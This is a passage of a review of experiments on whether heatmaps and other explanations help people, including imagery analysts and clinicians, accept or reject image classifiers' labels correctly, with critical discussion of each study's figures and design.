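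Even without an explanation, people can accept a large share of wrong labels. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) took ImageNet pictures that ResNet-101, a widely used classifier, had mislabelled. They showed each picture with its wrong label to five Mechanical Turk workers and asked whether the label was relevant to the image. For about 58% of the pictures, at least four of the five said yes.

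Many of those workers were being reasonable, because ImageNet records only one label for each picture, so a classifier that answers "wing" for a photograph of an airliner counts as wrong. Some people who accepted wrong labels in experiments with ImageNet pictures may likewise have had good reason to, because the labels fit the picture even though ImageNet doesn't count them as correct. This is less likely with the bird photographs in HIVE, since a bird belongs to only one species.

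### A comparison with a no-explanation group

*Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) showed each of 659 people one handwritten digit with the classifier's label and asked which digit it was. Like an analyst's task, this one focused on an image. The baseline group saw only the digit and the label, with no explanation. The others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, three nearest-neighbour examples, or a computer-written sentence explaining the label. For each type of explanation, half of the labels were wrong.

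Cau and colleagues also chose digits for which the classifier's uncertainty was either low or high. They estimated uncertainty by running the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much its answers varied. Participants did not see the estimate. The table gives the change in the log-odds of agreeing with the classifier, compared with the no-explanation group.

| Explanation | Classifier unsure | Classifier sure |
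|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +1.66 | −1.23 |
| Nearest-neighbour examples | +1.30 | +1.34 |

The odds of agreement are the number of people who agree divided by the number who do not. A change of +1.66 in the logarithm of the odds multiplies the odds by about 5.3, so if half of the no-explanation group had agreed with an unsure classifier, 84% of the heatmap group would have agreed. A change of −1.23 would lower agreement from 50% to 23%. All four changes in the table were statistically significant. The written sentences did not significantly change agreement in either case.

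People with heatmaps thus agreed more with the classifier's low-confidence labels and less with its high-confidence ones. In everyday use this would be harmful, since low-confidence labels are normally wrong more often. In this experiment, the heatmap group's accuracy did not differ significantly from the no-explanation group's, because Cau and colleagues had made right and wrong labels equally common at both confidence levels. They measured agreement across right and wrong labels together, so these changes in agreement are not changes in the wrong-acceptance rate.

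Participants usually failed to notice when the classifier was unsure. Cau and colleagues asked everyone who had seen an explanation how confident the classifier seemed. People recognised 84.3% of the cases in which it was sure but only 22.2% of those in which it was unsure. An explanation alone was therefore a poor substitute for a confidence score.

The clearest sign of overreliance came from the nearest-neighbour examples, which raised agreement at both levels. When the classifier was sure but wrong, people who saw these examples had about an eighth of the no-explanation group's odds of naming the digit correctly. If half of the no-explanation group had been right, only 11% of the people with examples would have been.

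This seems to conflict with HIVE, where example images made people better at telling right labels from wrong ones. The results probably differ because of what people already knew. HIVE's participants did not know what the chosen species looked like until they saw the examples. Everyone knows what a 7 looks like, so people learn little from examples of 7s. When the software picks the 7s that most resemble a badly written 1, the examples make the wrong label look plausible. An analyst who knows tanks well is closer to the people judging digits than to HIVE's participants.

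The experiment used a different set of eight digits for each type of explanation, so some of the differences between groups may come from the digits instead of the explanations. Eight digits are too few for such chance differences to average out. The classifier was adapted from AlexNet, a 2012 design. Each participant made only one decision, so nobody had a chance to learn when to distrust the classifier.

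### Evidence from partly hidden pictures

Stock and Cisse also compared people's answers with and without an explanation, using adversarial images. They altered ImageNet pictures from 20 classes very slightly, which cut ResNet-101's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. Workers then saw the classifier's wrong label with either the whole picture or only the eight regions that LIME rated most important. Agreement with the wrong labels was 22.01% for whole pictures and 30.80% for the LIME regions.

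Stock and Cisse considered this a benefit because they thought the explanation reduced the impact of the classifier's mistakes by helping people see why the label made sense. Their examples suggest two different effects. In one picture, the regions showed a tripod that was really there, though most workers had not accepted "tripod" as a label for the whole scene. In others, labelled "torch" and "honeycomb", the regions looked like the label only because the rest of the picture was missing. The overall figure combines the first effect, which would help an analyst, with the second, which is overreliance.

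The design also makes the result hard to apply to heatmaps. An analyst normally sees the overlay on or next to the whole picture and can check the highlighted part against its surroundings, but most of the picture was hidden from these workers. This may explain part of the increase, because it could make any label harder to reject. The comparison included no correctly labelled images, so it does not show whether people would also have accepted more correct labels.

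Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, also used partly hidden pictures. They asked 62 people whether faces looked angry or happy. Participants first saw only the 5% of pixels that a heatmap method had rated most important to a classifier, and the visible share then rose in steps to 60%. The heatmap methods were simple pixel gradients, Guided Backpropagation, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the classifier's score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the pixels. The classifier labelled only about 59% of the faces correctly.

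People recognised the emotions best with Guided Backpropagation. But when between 6% and 19% of the pixels were visible, they also gave the classifier's wrong answer for mislabelled faces more often with this method than with the other two. Biessmann and Refiano describe this as a trend and conclude that more intuitive explanations also lead people to repeat a classifier's mistakes.

The data do not fully support that conclusion. Participants never saw the classifier's label, so they could not accept or reject it, and there was no group without explanations. They could also answer "I don't know", and when few pixels were visible, they did so much less often with Guided Backpropagation than with simple gradients. Because there were only two emotions to choose from, any wrong answer on a mislabelled face matched the classifier's. People who answered more often would therefore have matched its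 mistakes more often, even if the explanation had not steered them towards those mistakes. Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation's maps barely change when a network's learned weights are randomised, so these participants may have learned little about the classifier from the maps.

### Accepting suggestions from an AI with a heatmap

In a 2023 experiment by Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada, participants saw an image with an AI's label and had to accept or reject the label, which is close to what an analyst does. Müller reports that people accepted more labels when they saw an extended form of heatmap, whether the AI was right or wrong, and that their accuracy did not improve. The result is weaker evidence about the plain overlays that most tools use, because the experiment tested an extended heatmap.

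In *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention* (2023), the same three researchers examined what makes a heatmap persuasive, using the tasks of screening pictures of bodies for obesity and detecting drowsiness in faces. They biased their classifiers' training images and starting weights to produce some Grad-CAM maps that were easy to interpret and others that were not, and confirmed the difference in a preliminary experiment. They then measured trust, including people's willingness to accept the AI's answers. In the harder task, merely showing a heatmap lowered trust, but trust was higher the easier the map was to interpret. If that holds for analysts, an easily interpreted map would make them trust a label more, even a wrong one.

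## Why a heatmap reads as confirmation, and when it helps instead

An easily interpreted heatmap may raise trust because it matches what the viewer expected to see. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed that people interpret a heatmap by comparing it with the one they would have drawn. Before seeing the map, people assume the classifier will give the label they would give. If the map resembles the one they would draw for a particular label, they become more confident that the classifier chose that label.

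### A map on the right object

Yang, Folke and Shafto expressed this as a formula. For each possible label *c*,

belief after seeing the map ∝ *P*(*c*) × exp[−*λ* × (1 − *s*)]

*P*(*c*) is how likely the person thought the label was before seeing the map. The similarity *s* is how closely the displayed map matches the one people would draw for that label, where 1 is a perfect match. *λ* sets how much a mismatch counts against a label.

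Suppose a picture shows a vehicle in front of a barn, the map covers the vehicle, and *λ* is 5 (the numbers here are invented). The map's similarity to the one people would draw for each label is 0.90 for "tank", 0.85 for "truck" and 0.30 for "barn". Someone who had thought "tank" and "barn" equally likely would now be 95% sure of "tank". Someone who had been undecided between "tank" and "truck" would be only 56% sure of "tank", because the maps people would draw for those two labels cover the same vehicle.

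An analyst who already sees the label "tank" can make the same comparison and find that the map highlights the expected area. That is good evidence against "barn" but almost none against "truck". If the analyst never thinks of "truck", the map will seem to confirm "tank".

The three researchers tested the formula on 89 pictures, 59 of which ResNet-50 had mislabelled. Participants chose which of two labels they thought the network had given each picture; 46 of them saw a heatmap and 41 did not. The drawn maps came from other people, who marked the regions they considered important for each label. The formula's predictions for individual pictures had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the answers of people who saw heatmaps. Part of this fit comes from *P*(*c*), which the researchers took from the group without heatmaps, but including the maps made the predictions significantly more accurate. The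 experiment therefore supports the idea that people compare maps in this way. It does not test whether they then accept a displayed label, because participants never saw one.

A 2021 study cited by Müller provides more direct evidence. People in that study inferred that an AI was right when its map marked informative areas. The theory also fits HIVE, where knowing the name of the right class did not help people choose between the maps.

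### Attention and effort

A heatmap may also draw attention away from the rest of the picture. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a VGG-16 network would detect a cat or a horse in new photographs. For each prediction, participants could study 12 similar pictures that the network had got right or wrong. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of these pictures. Everyone listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. Features that a heatmap could mark, such as legs or ears, made up 83.9% of those listed by people with heatmaps and 54.6% of those listed by people without them, who mentioned the background and colours more often.

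Contrast and lighting can affect a label too, but they have no single location for a heatmap to mark. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that heatmaps lead people to give such properties less weight. Their data cannot settle this, because people who saw heatmaps may have noticed legs and ears more often without noticing the lighting any less.

Research on visual inspection gives stronger evidence. According to Müller, correctly placed highlights consistently help people find targets, while misplaced ones make them miss real targets and report false ones. In a quality-control experiment she and her colleagues ran with a simulated AI, people performed worse with misplaced highlights than with no explanation. An analyst studying a red patch on one vehicle could similarly overlook a second vehicle outside it. But most of these experiments used highlights to point out targets, whereas a heatmap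 is supposed to explain a label.

Interpreting a heatmap also takes effort. Müller found studies in which heatmaps slowed people down or overloaded them, and both AI developers and laypeople reported these problems. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, an analyst has to examine 20 maps on average to come across one wrong label. At 15 seconds a map, that takes five minutes, and the map may still not reveal the error, so skipping the check could be sensible.

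The evidence that people accept wrong labels to save effort is weaker. Their slower answers show that they spend time on heatmaps, which is almost the opposite of saving effort. Fatigue also cannot explain the digit experiment by Cau and colleagues, in which heatmaps raised agreement with the classifier when its confidence was low, even though each person made only one decision.

### What a heatmap cannot verify

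Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that even a careful look at a heatmap usually does not reveal whether the label is right. In their view, an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people check whether the machine's answer is correct.

Their main example is a maze. An AI reports that there is a way through and highlights the route. Finding a route could take a long search, but anyone can check the highlighted one by following it and looking for walls. The check can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it, since another route may exist even if the highlighted one runs into a wall.

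A heatmap offers no such shortcut, because it marks the vehicle that led to the label "tank" but the analyst still has to decide whether that vehicle is a tank. A heatmap that highlights something clearly irrelevant, such as the waves in a picture labelled "lighthouse", does give the viewer a reason to distrust the label. But Fok and Weld point out that people may find it easier to explain the mismatch away.

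If they are right, making heatmaps more accurate would not help much, because even a perfect record of how the classifier arrived at a label would not show whether the label is correct. The studies in Müller's review are consistent with this, since people usually performed about as well with badly distorted heatmaps as with normal ones.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 experiments on many kinds of data. They looked at whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. This happened in all five experiments whose explanations let people verify the AI's answer, and most of those five involved answering questions. It happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence score. Three of the 24 involved image classification, with heatmaps, prototypes or nearest-neighbour examples as explanations.

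The pattern is striking, but it is not a strong test of the theory. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow verification after the experiments had been published. Mazes and trivia questions also differ from the other tasks in ways besides whether their explanations allow verification. Requiring a person and an AI together to do better than either alone is also a demanding standard, which a heatmap could fail even if it reduced the number of wrong labels that people accept.

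*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with more than 40 authors, similarly proposes that subject experts should test an AI's outputs against established knowledge and real-world outcomes, instead of relying on explanations produced after the fact. For satellite imagery, that could mean comparing a classifier's past labels with what was later found on the ground.

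### The pattern across 68 studies

Müller's review is the broadest source on how often heatmaps help. It covers 68 studies published between 2016 and 2024, 47 of which compared heatmaps with no explanation. Of these 47, 55.3% reported a benefit, 29.8% a negative effect and 70.2% no difference, with some studies reporting more than one of these results.

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report several results. A study would count in all three groups if its heatmaps helped people when the label was right, misled them when it was wrong and made no difference to their speed. Of the 47 studies, 26 reported a benefit, 14 a negative effect and 33 a null effect, for a total of 73 entries.

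The percentages also don't measure how large the effects are. A tiny benefit in one condition counts as much as a large benefit throughout, so 55.3% does not mean that heatmaps help people 55.3% of the time, or that benefits outweigh costs. Müller warns against reading too much into these figures. She did not exclude studies with small samples or weak methods, and only 52.9% of the 68 reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. Some null results may therefore come from studies too small to detect a real effect, and some benefits may be due to chance.

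The results are clearer when divided by task. Müller found most of the benefits in AI-focused tasks, such as guessing which label the classifier will give. Benefits were rarer in image-focused tasks, where people decide what the image shows with the classifier's help. The effect of the classifier's mistakes also differed between the two kinds of task.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
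| AI-focused task | Little help, sometimes harm | Most of the benefits |
| Image-focused task | The few benefits | No help, sometimes harm |

The difference probably comes from what people need the heatmap for. Someone predicting a classifier's behaviour can usually see what the picture shows, but needs a hint when the classifier is wrong. A heatmap that highlights an unexpected part of the image provides that hint. Someone trying to identify an unfamiliar bird needs to know which features to look at. The heatmap can point them out if the classifier is right, but may point to misleading ones if it is wrong.

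Even in AI-focused tasks, heatmaps helped only with certain mistakes. They helped people notice when a classifier relied on something in the background. When a classifier kept confusing two similar species of fox, heatmaps did not help people learn which label it would choose. Müller thinks this was because the maps looked almost the same for right and wrong labels. The fox mistake resembles confusing a tank with another tracked vehicle.

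The evidence for the bottom row of the table is thin. Müller cites five studies for the finding that heatmaps help in image-focused tasks when the classifier is right. In two of them, people predicted the classifier's labels, which she elsewhere classes as an AI-focused task. Two others used heatmaps to teach people to tell similar categories apart, then tested them. Only the fifth, a study of doctors, resembles an analyst's use of a classifier.

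An analyst's work is usually image-focused because the analyst has to report what is on the ground. The report's readers want to know whether there is a tank at the site, not which label the software would give. The work becomes AI-focused when an agency asks its analysts to test a new classifier or find out why an old one has started making mistakes.

Accepting or rejecting a label falls somewhere between an AI-focused and an image-focused task. Müller classed one such experiment as AI-focused, but concedes that she classed another with the same structure as image-focused. Whether the analyst can identify the object unaided may matter more. An analyst who can see that a vehicle is a tank can reject the label "truck" without a heatmap, while one who can't will not learn what the vehicle is from a red patch over it.

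### Predicting the classifier's mistakes

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest experiment in favour of heatmaps. It showed 631 participants pictures and asked which of two labels ResNet-50 had given each one. Bayesian Teaching chooses explanations by simulating a learner and picking the training images most likely to lead that learner to the classifier's label. Applied to pixels instead of whole images, it produces a heatmap.

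In one trial, the network labelled a picture of a barn with a weathervane as "flagpole". Someone who sees a barn will expect the label "barn", but the heatmap emphasised the weathervane more than the building. Yang, Vong and colleagues call this expectation "belief projection", because people project their own view of the picture onto the classifier.

The researchers chose the pictures so that the network was wrong on two thirds of them. The table shows how often people correctly predicted the network's label when they saw no explanation (76 people) and when they saw both heatmaps and helpful examples (66 people).

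| | No explanation | Heatmaps and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Network wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All pictures | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Correct predictions of the network's errors rose by more than 11 percentage points, apparently because of the heatmaps. Across all versions of the experiment, heatmaps multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 1.5 when the network was wrong, while examples made no significant difference in those cases. When the network was right, heatmaps lowered the odds of a correct prediction, multiplying them by about 0.57.

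The overall improvement depends on how often the network was wrong. If it had been right on 90% of the pictures, the same rates would give 80.0% correct predictions without explanations and 75.4% with them. The two groups would do equally well if the network were right about 64% of the time, and above that accuracy the explanations would lower the share of correct predictions.

Participants who saw explanations expected more errors overall but were only slightly better at telling which labels were wrong. Measured in the same way as for HIVE, sensitivity rose from about 0.60 to 0.65, while the criterion moved from −0.75 to −0.48, meaning that participants leaned less towards expecting a right label. These figures come from group averages, and people with explanations varied more, which may hide some improvement. More doubt helps someone who trusts a poor classifier too much, but it would lead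 an analyst with a good classifier to reject many correct labels.

Heatmaps made people more doubtful here, whereas in several image-focused experiments they made people more accepting. Yang, Vong and colleagues suggest that some maps raised doubts by marking parts of the picture typical of neither label. The instructions also reminded participants that the "robot" sometimes makes mistakes, and participants saw no label they could agree with.

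Alqaraawi and colleagues found a smaller benefit. People who had seen heatmaps of the example pictures predicted the network's behaviour correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others, a difference that was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). Showing the network's scores made no significant difference. With or without heatmaps, participants predicted that the network would be right in 67.3% of cases, when it was right in only 42.9%, and they predicted fewer than half of its errors. The researchers could not tell from this design whether heatmaps helped people predict errors in particular.

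### Finding faulty classifiers

Heatmaps have their best record in helping people detect faulty classifiers. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the classifier's labels and heatmaps, and judged whether the classifier was ready for sale. Of the five versions tested, one worked normally and the others had faults, such as random numbers in the final layer or reliance on the background to identify the breed.

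Müller reports that heatmaps made people less likely to recommend a faulty classifier and more likely to recommend a normal one. The original hope was that explanations would do both, but experiments on individual labels rarely show this combination. Participants still did not fully reject the faulty classifiers, and the researchers concluded that heatmaps were of limited value.

The benefit also depended on what was wrong with the classifier. According to Müller, a 2022 paper from the same group found that heatmaps helped when the classifier relied on the background. They did not help when it had learned from mislabelled pictures, its weights had been reset, or the pictures were of a kind it had not been trained on. In those cases, people tended to ignore the heatmaps and judge the classifier by its labels.

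A classifier's labels can be enough on their own to reveal that it was trained on bad data. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a partial rerun of the quality-testing experiment with a trained neural network in place of the human testers. The simulated tester had to detect randomised labels in the training data. It was right more than 95% of the time when it had the classifier's labels, but only 50–65% when it had pictures and heatmaps. A program may miss things in a heatmap that a person would notice, so this is weak evidence about people.

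Professional developers interviewed for studies in Müller's review found heatmaps useful for forming and testing ideas about which features a classifier relied on. But some stopped looking for other faults once a few examples had suggested one.

### Overriding wrong advice on familiar images

People do not always defer to a classifier. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022), 132 people identified distorted pictures of everyday things such as bears, bicycles and ovens. Each person classified 192 pictures with an AI's help and 64 without. The AI's suggestions appeared in green, with darker shades for higher confidence. Depending on the participant, the AI was less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate.

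All three classifiers improved people's accuracy. Participants using the weakest one were more accurate than that classifier alone, so they must have overridden many of its mistakes. Participants' accuracy came close to an upper limit that the researchers calculated by counting an answer as correct whenever either the person or the classifier was right.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest three reasons. People are experts at recognising everyday objects, they had to rate their confidence in each answer, and they learned the correct answer after every picture. Imagery analysts have the expertise, but they often find out much later, or never, whether a label was right. The experiment had no heatmaps, so it shows how well people can do with a label and a confidence score, but not whether a heatmap would have helped or harmed them.

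The researchers concluded that participants showed no automation bias, but their test was lenient. It only required participants to do better than someone who always accepts the classifier's label. Passing it rules out complete dependence, but a person who passes could still accept too many wrong labels. With the two more accurate classifiers, participants' results were closer to those of the classifier alone.

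The same three researchers tested the confidence display on 135 people in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023). This time, people classified each picture before seeing the AI's advice. Compared with showing only the top label, showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier and lowered them by 23% with the worst. The researchers suspect the worst classifier's confidence scores misled people because the scores poorly matched how often it was right.

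### Right and wrong advice in a 2026 experiment

Most of this evidence comes from older classifiers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested explanations from a much newer model, GPT-5.1, although these were written explanations, not heatmaps. The 240 participants judged whether the prices in used-car listings were reasonable. The AI's verdict, based on each listing's photographs and specifications together, was right for 75% of the listings. Some participants also saw a written explanation, some saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, and some saw both the explanation and the separate verdicts.

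| Shown with the overall verdict | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| Separate verdicts, each explained | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

From the top row to the bottom, acceptance rose by about nine percentage points for both right and wrong verdicts. Accuracy improved because there were three times as many right verdicts as wrong ones. Every group would have done better by accepting every verdict, which would have made 75% of its decisions correct.

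Explanations alone look slightly better than this. Averaged over the groups, they raised acceptance of right verdicts from 69.9% to 74.6%, a statistically significant increase, and acceptance of wrong ones from 60.0% to 62.3%, which was not significant. But the difference between these two effects was not significant either, so the experiment gives no good evidence that explanations helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. There were only a third as many wrong verdicts as right ones, which made an effect on acceptance of wrong verdicts harder to detect.

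When the separate verdicts agreed with each other, showing them raised acceptance of wrong overall verdicts from 62.5% to 75.0%. Participants seem to have treated the agreement as proof, much as a viewer might treat a heatmap in the expected place. But both verdicts came from the same model, and Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, which could have served as a warning, showing them made almost no difference to what people accepted.

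## Experiments with clinicians reading medical images

Few participants in the experiments described so far had trained to read the images they saw. Doctors are a closer match for imagery analysts. They spend years learning to read particular kinds of image, and in these experiments they have to decide what an image shows while seeing a named diagnosis, the equivalent of the label, beside it.

### Retinal photographs with and without disease

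Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it from photographs on a five-step scale that starts at no disease. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019), ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 such photographs under three conditions: unaided, with a bar chart of the classifier's predictions for the five grades, and with both the bar chart and a heatmap made with integrated gradients. Like a confidence score, the bar chart shows how strongly the classifier favours each grade but doesn't explain why, so the second condition is a proper baseline for the heatmap.

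The bar chart alone made the doctors more accurate. With the heatmap as well, their accuracy improved for patients who had the disease (*P* < 0.001) but fell for patients who did not (*P* = 0.006). Müller describes this decline as experts "hallucinating problems where in fact there are none". It matters because most people screened are healthy. According to Modern Retina's *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019), which reports a talk with one of the researchers, 70% of the photographs showed no disease.

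Another version of the abstract, Taly, Joseph and colleagues' (2019) *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, reports the size of the benefit. It covers nine readers and 1,804 photographs, so its figures may differ slightly from the final ones. On photographs with disease, the doctors chose exactly the right grade 47.5% of the time unaided, 56.9% with the bar chart, and 61.5% with the bar chart and heatmap. The classifier alone was right 57.5% of the time. Adding the heatmap to the bar chart thus raised the doctors' accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, although each of their figures has a margin of error of more than five points either way.

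Sayres and colleagues also calculated how often the doctors detected disease that was at least moderate, and how often they wrongly reported it.

| | Unaided | Bar chart | Bar chart and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse disease detected | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Moderate or worse disease wrongly reported | 3.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |

On the signal detection measures applied earlier to HIVE, the unaided doctors in this table had a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 2.65, far above anything in HIVE. The bar chart raised it to 2.91, and adding the heatmap did not change it. The criterion fell from 0.50 unaided to 0.31 with the bar chart and 0.24 with the heatmap. It is positive because the doctors leaned towards "no serious disease", and each kind of help reduced that lean. On these averages, the heatmap made doctors slightly readier to report disease without making them any better at recognising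 it. This is only the most likely reading, because chance could explain the difference between the last two columns.

A general shift towards more severe grades could also produce the other results. Unaided doctors missed about a fifth of the moderate or worse cases, so grading more severely would correct some of their mistakes on diseased eyes and create new ones on healthy eyes.

Still, the heatmap may have been more useful for certain photographs. Taly and colleagues report that it gave extra help when the picture quality was poor, when disease was present but the classifier was unsure, and in advanced cases with features that doctors often missed, such as scars from laser treatment. A doctor who knows what a laser scar looks like only needs to be shown where it is. But on a healthy retina the heatmap can only highlight normal tissue, which a doctor may mistake for an early sign of disease.

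The doctors' confidence rose with each level of help, according to Modern Retina. The rise from the bar chart to the heatmap was largely unjustified if their ability to recognise serious disease stayed the same. They also took longer to grade images with help than without it, though grading times fell as the experiment went on, most sharply with the heatmap. The doctors may have learned to interpret the heatmaps quickly, or they may have stopped studying them.

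Experience affected how much the doctors could add to the classifier. With its help, general ophthalmologists roughly matched its accuracy, while retina specialists exceeded it, so the specialists must have corrected some of its mistakes. But they exceeded it with the bar chart alone as well as with the heatmap, so they did not need the heatmap to do this.

An experiment on brain scans also found that the AI's prediction improved accuracy more than the heatmap did. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans in three successive conditions: alone, with an AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus a heatmap. The heatmap came from SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over several noisy copies of the image. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when the heatmap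 was added. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. If every surgeon read every scan, it amounts to about 7 more correct readings out of 875, compared with about 45 for the prediction.

The review covers heatmaps and other explanations across medical imaging, so it is a good place to look for stronger results. But it rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, including the neurosurgeons' experiment.

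### A biased classifier whose heatmaps revealed the fault

A heatmap should be most useful when a classifier relies on something plainly irrelevant. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and several colleagues built classifiers with this fault and tested whether clinicians would notice.

The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at hospitals in 13 US states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For six patients they also saw a classifier's rating of how likely each diagnosis was, and for three of those six the classifier was biased. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of the participants saw heatmaps with the ratings and 231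 did not.

One of the biased classifiers gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. It had learned to estimate age from the X-ray, partly from bone density, and its heatmaps highlighted bones outside the lungs. Since pneumonia is a lung infection, this was probably as clear a warning as a heatmap can give.

Without help from a classifier, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The table shows how much their accuracy changed with one, in percentage points. Three of the figures come from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, and the one for biased classifiers with heatmaps comes from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

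| | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate classifier | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased classifier | −11.3 | about −9 |

With a biased classifier, clinicians' accuracy fell from 73% to about 62% without heatmaps and to about 64% with them, so the heatmaps restored at most about a fifth of the lost accuracy. Clinicians who saw a classifier highlight an elderly patient's bones still diagnosed pneumonia that the patient did not have.

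In both rows, clinicians with heatmaps did slightly better than those without, so the figures do not support the claim, often made about this result, that explanations mislead people. The biased ratings caused the harm, and the heatmaps failed to prevent it. The experiment gives agencies little reason to expect heatmaps to act as a safeguard, but some reassurance that they will not make matters worse, at least for faults that show up outside the relevant part of the picture.

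The safeguard matters because regulators have relied on it. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical software, has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Sarah Jabbour, who led the research, told the University of Michigan that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. Someone who takes a heatmap as a rough guide to which parts of the image the software used may see coloured bones and not notice a problem. A clinician would also need to know that bone density indicates age, and suspect that the classifier was using age as a shortcut.

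The task gave the clinicians little chance to work this out. In the quality-testing experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, participants judged a classifier as a whole after seeing many of its labels, and heatmaps helped them. Jabbour's clinicians had to decide about one patient at a time, and only three of their cases came from biased classifiers. A fault that is obvious across a hundred heatmaps can look like a quirk in one. This suggests that hospitals should assign the search for such faults to whoever tests the software before clinicians use it.

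The researchers measured correct diagnoses, not acceptance, so a wrong-acceptance rate can't be calculated from their figures. Most of these clinicians were also not specialists in reading X-rays. They work with X-rays daily but rely on radiologists for difficult ones, and a radiologist might have been quicker to object to a heatmap that highlighted the wrong organ.

### Who gained when the advice was right

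In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors of internal or emergency medicine, who often have to read chest X-rays without a radiologist at night or at weekends. Each doctor reviewed eight patients. Every case came with written findings and a proposed diagnosis, and for half of the cases, arrows on the X-ray marked the area that supported it. A senior radiologist on the team had prepared all of this advice, including the arrows, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

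With arrows, the non-radiologists' accuracy rose by 5.66 percentage points, which was just statistically significant (*p* = 0.042). The radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.41 points, which was not significant (*p* = 0.120). Gaube and colleagues concluded that doctors without specialist training benefit most. Their plausible explanation is that a radiologist who reads "fluid at the base of the left lung" knows where to look, whereas another doctor may need the arrow.

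The evidence for a difference between the groups is weaker than it seems. One result fell just below the usual threshold for significance and the other above it, but the gap between them is only about two points, and the main statistical model did not test it. The radiologists also had less room to improve. They were right in 94.6% of cases when told that the advice came from an AI and shown arrows, compared with 86.8% for the other group. In the one very difficult case, the arrows appeared to help the radiologists a good deal too.

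The supposed source of the advice may also have mattered. In that model, arrows multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.30 when the doctors believed the advice came from a human radiologist. When it supposedly came from an AI, the model's estimates imply a multiplier of only about 1.3. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.139), but the estimates give little reason to assume that arrows would help as much in an AI tool.

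All the advice was correct, which is a larger problem for studying overreliance. The researchers counted a doctor as accurate whenever he or she agreed with the advice, so a doctor who agreed with everything would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore could not measure how often doctors accepted wrong advice.

Gaube and colleagues wrote that they used only correct advice because they wanted to test an ideal case and feared that a few mistakes among eight patients would make the adviser look incompetent. In their earlier experiment with the same X-rays, some of the advice was wrong, and doctors often failed to dismiss it. They expected the new participants would have failed too.

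The experiment also could not test the effect of explanations on images of healthy patients, where the retinal heatmaps did harm. One of the eight patients was healthy, but the researchers left that case out of the analysis because there was nothing for an arrow to mark. A computed heatmap can highlight areas even when there is no disease, and no radiologist checks which areas it highlights.

### The form and timing of an explanation

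Arrows and heatmaps are local explanations, meaning they concern the image in front of the reader. A global explanation describes how the classifier works in general, for example by showing prototypes of each diagnosis. Prinster and colleagues compared the two in a 2024 experiment on AI-assisted reading of X-rays. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), radiologists who received local explanations became more accurate, and more receptive to the AI's recommendations, than those who received global ones, and they were largely unaware of the influence.

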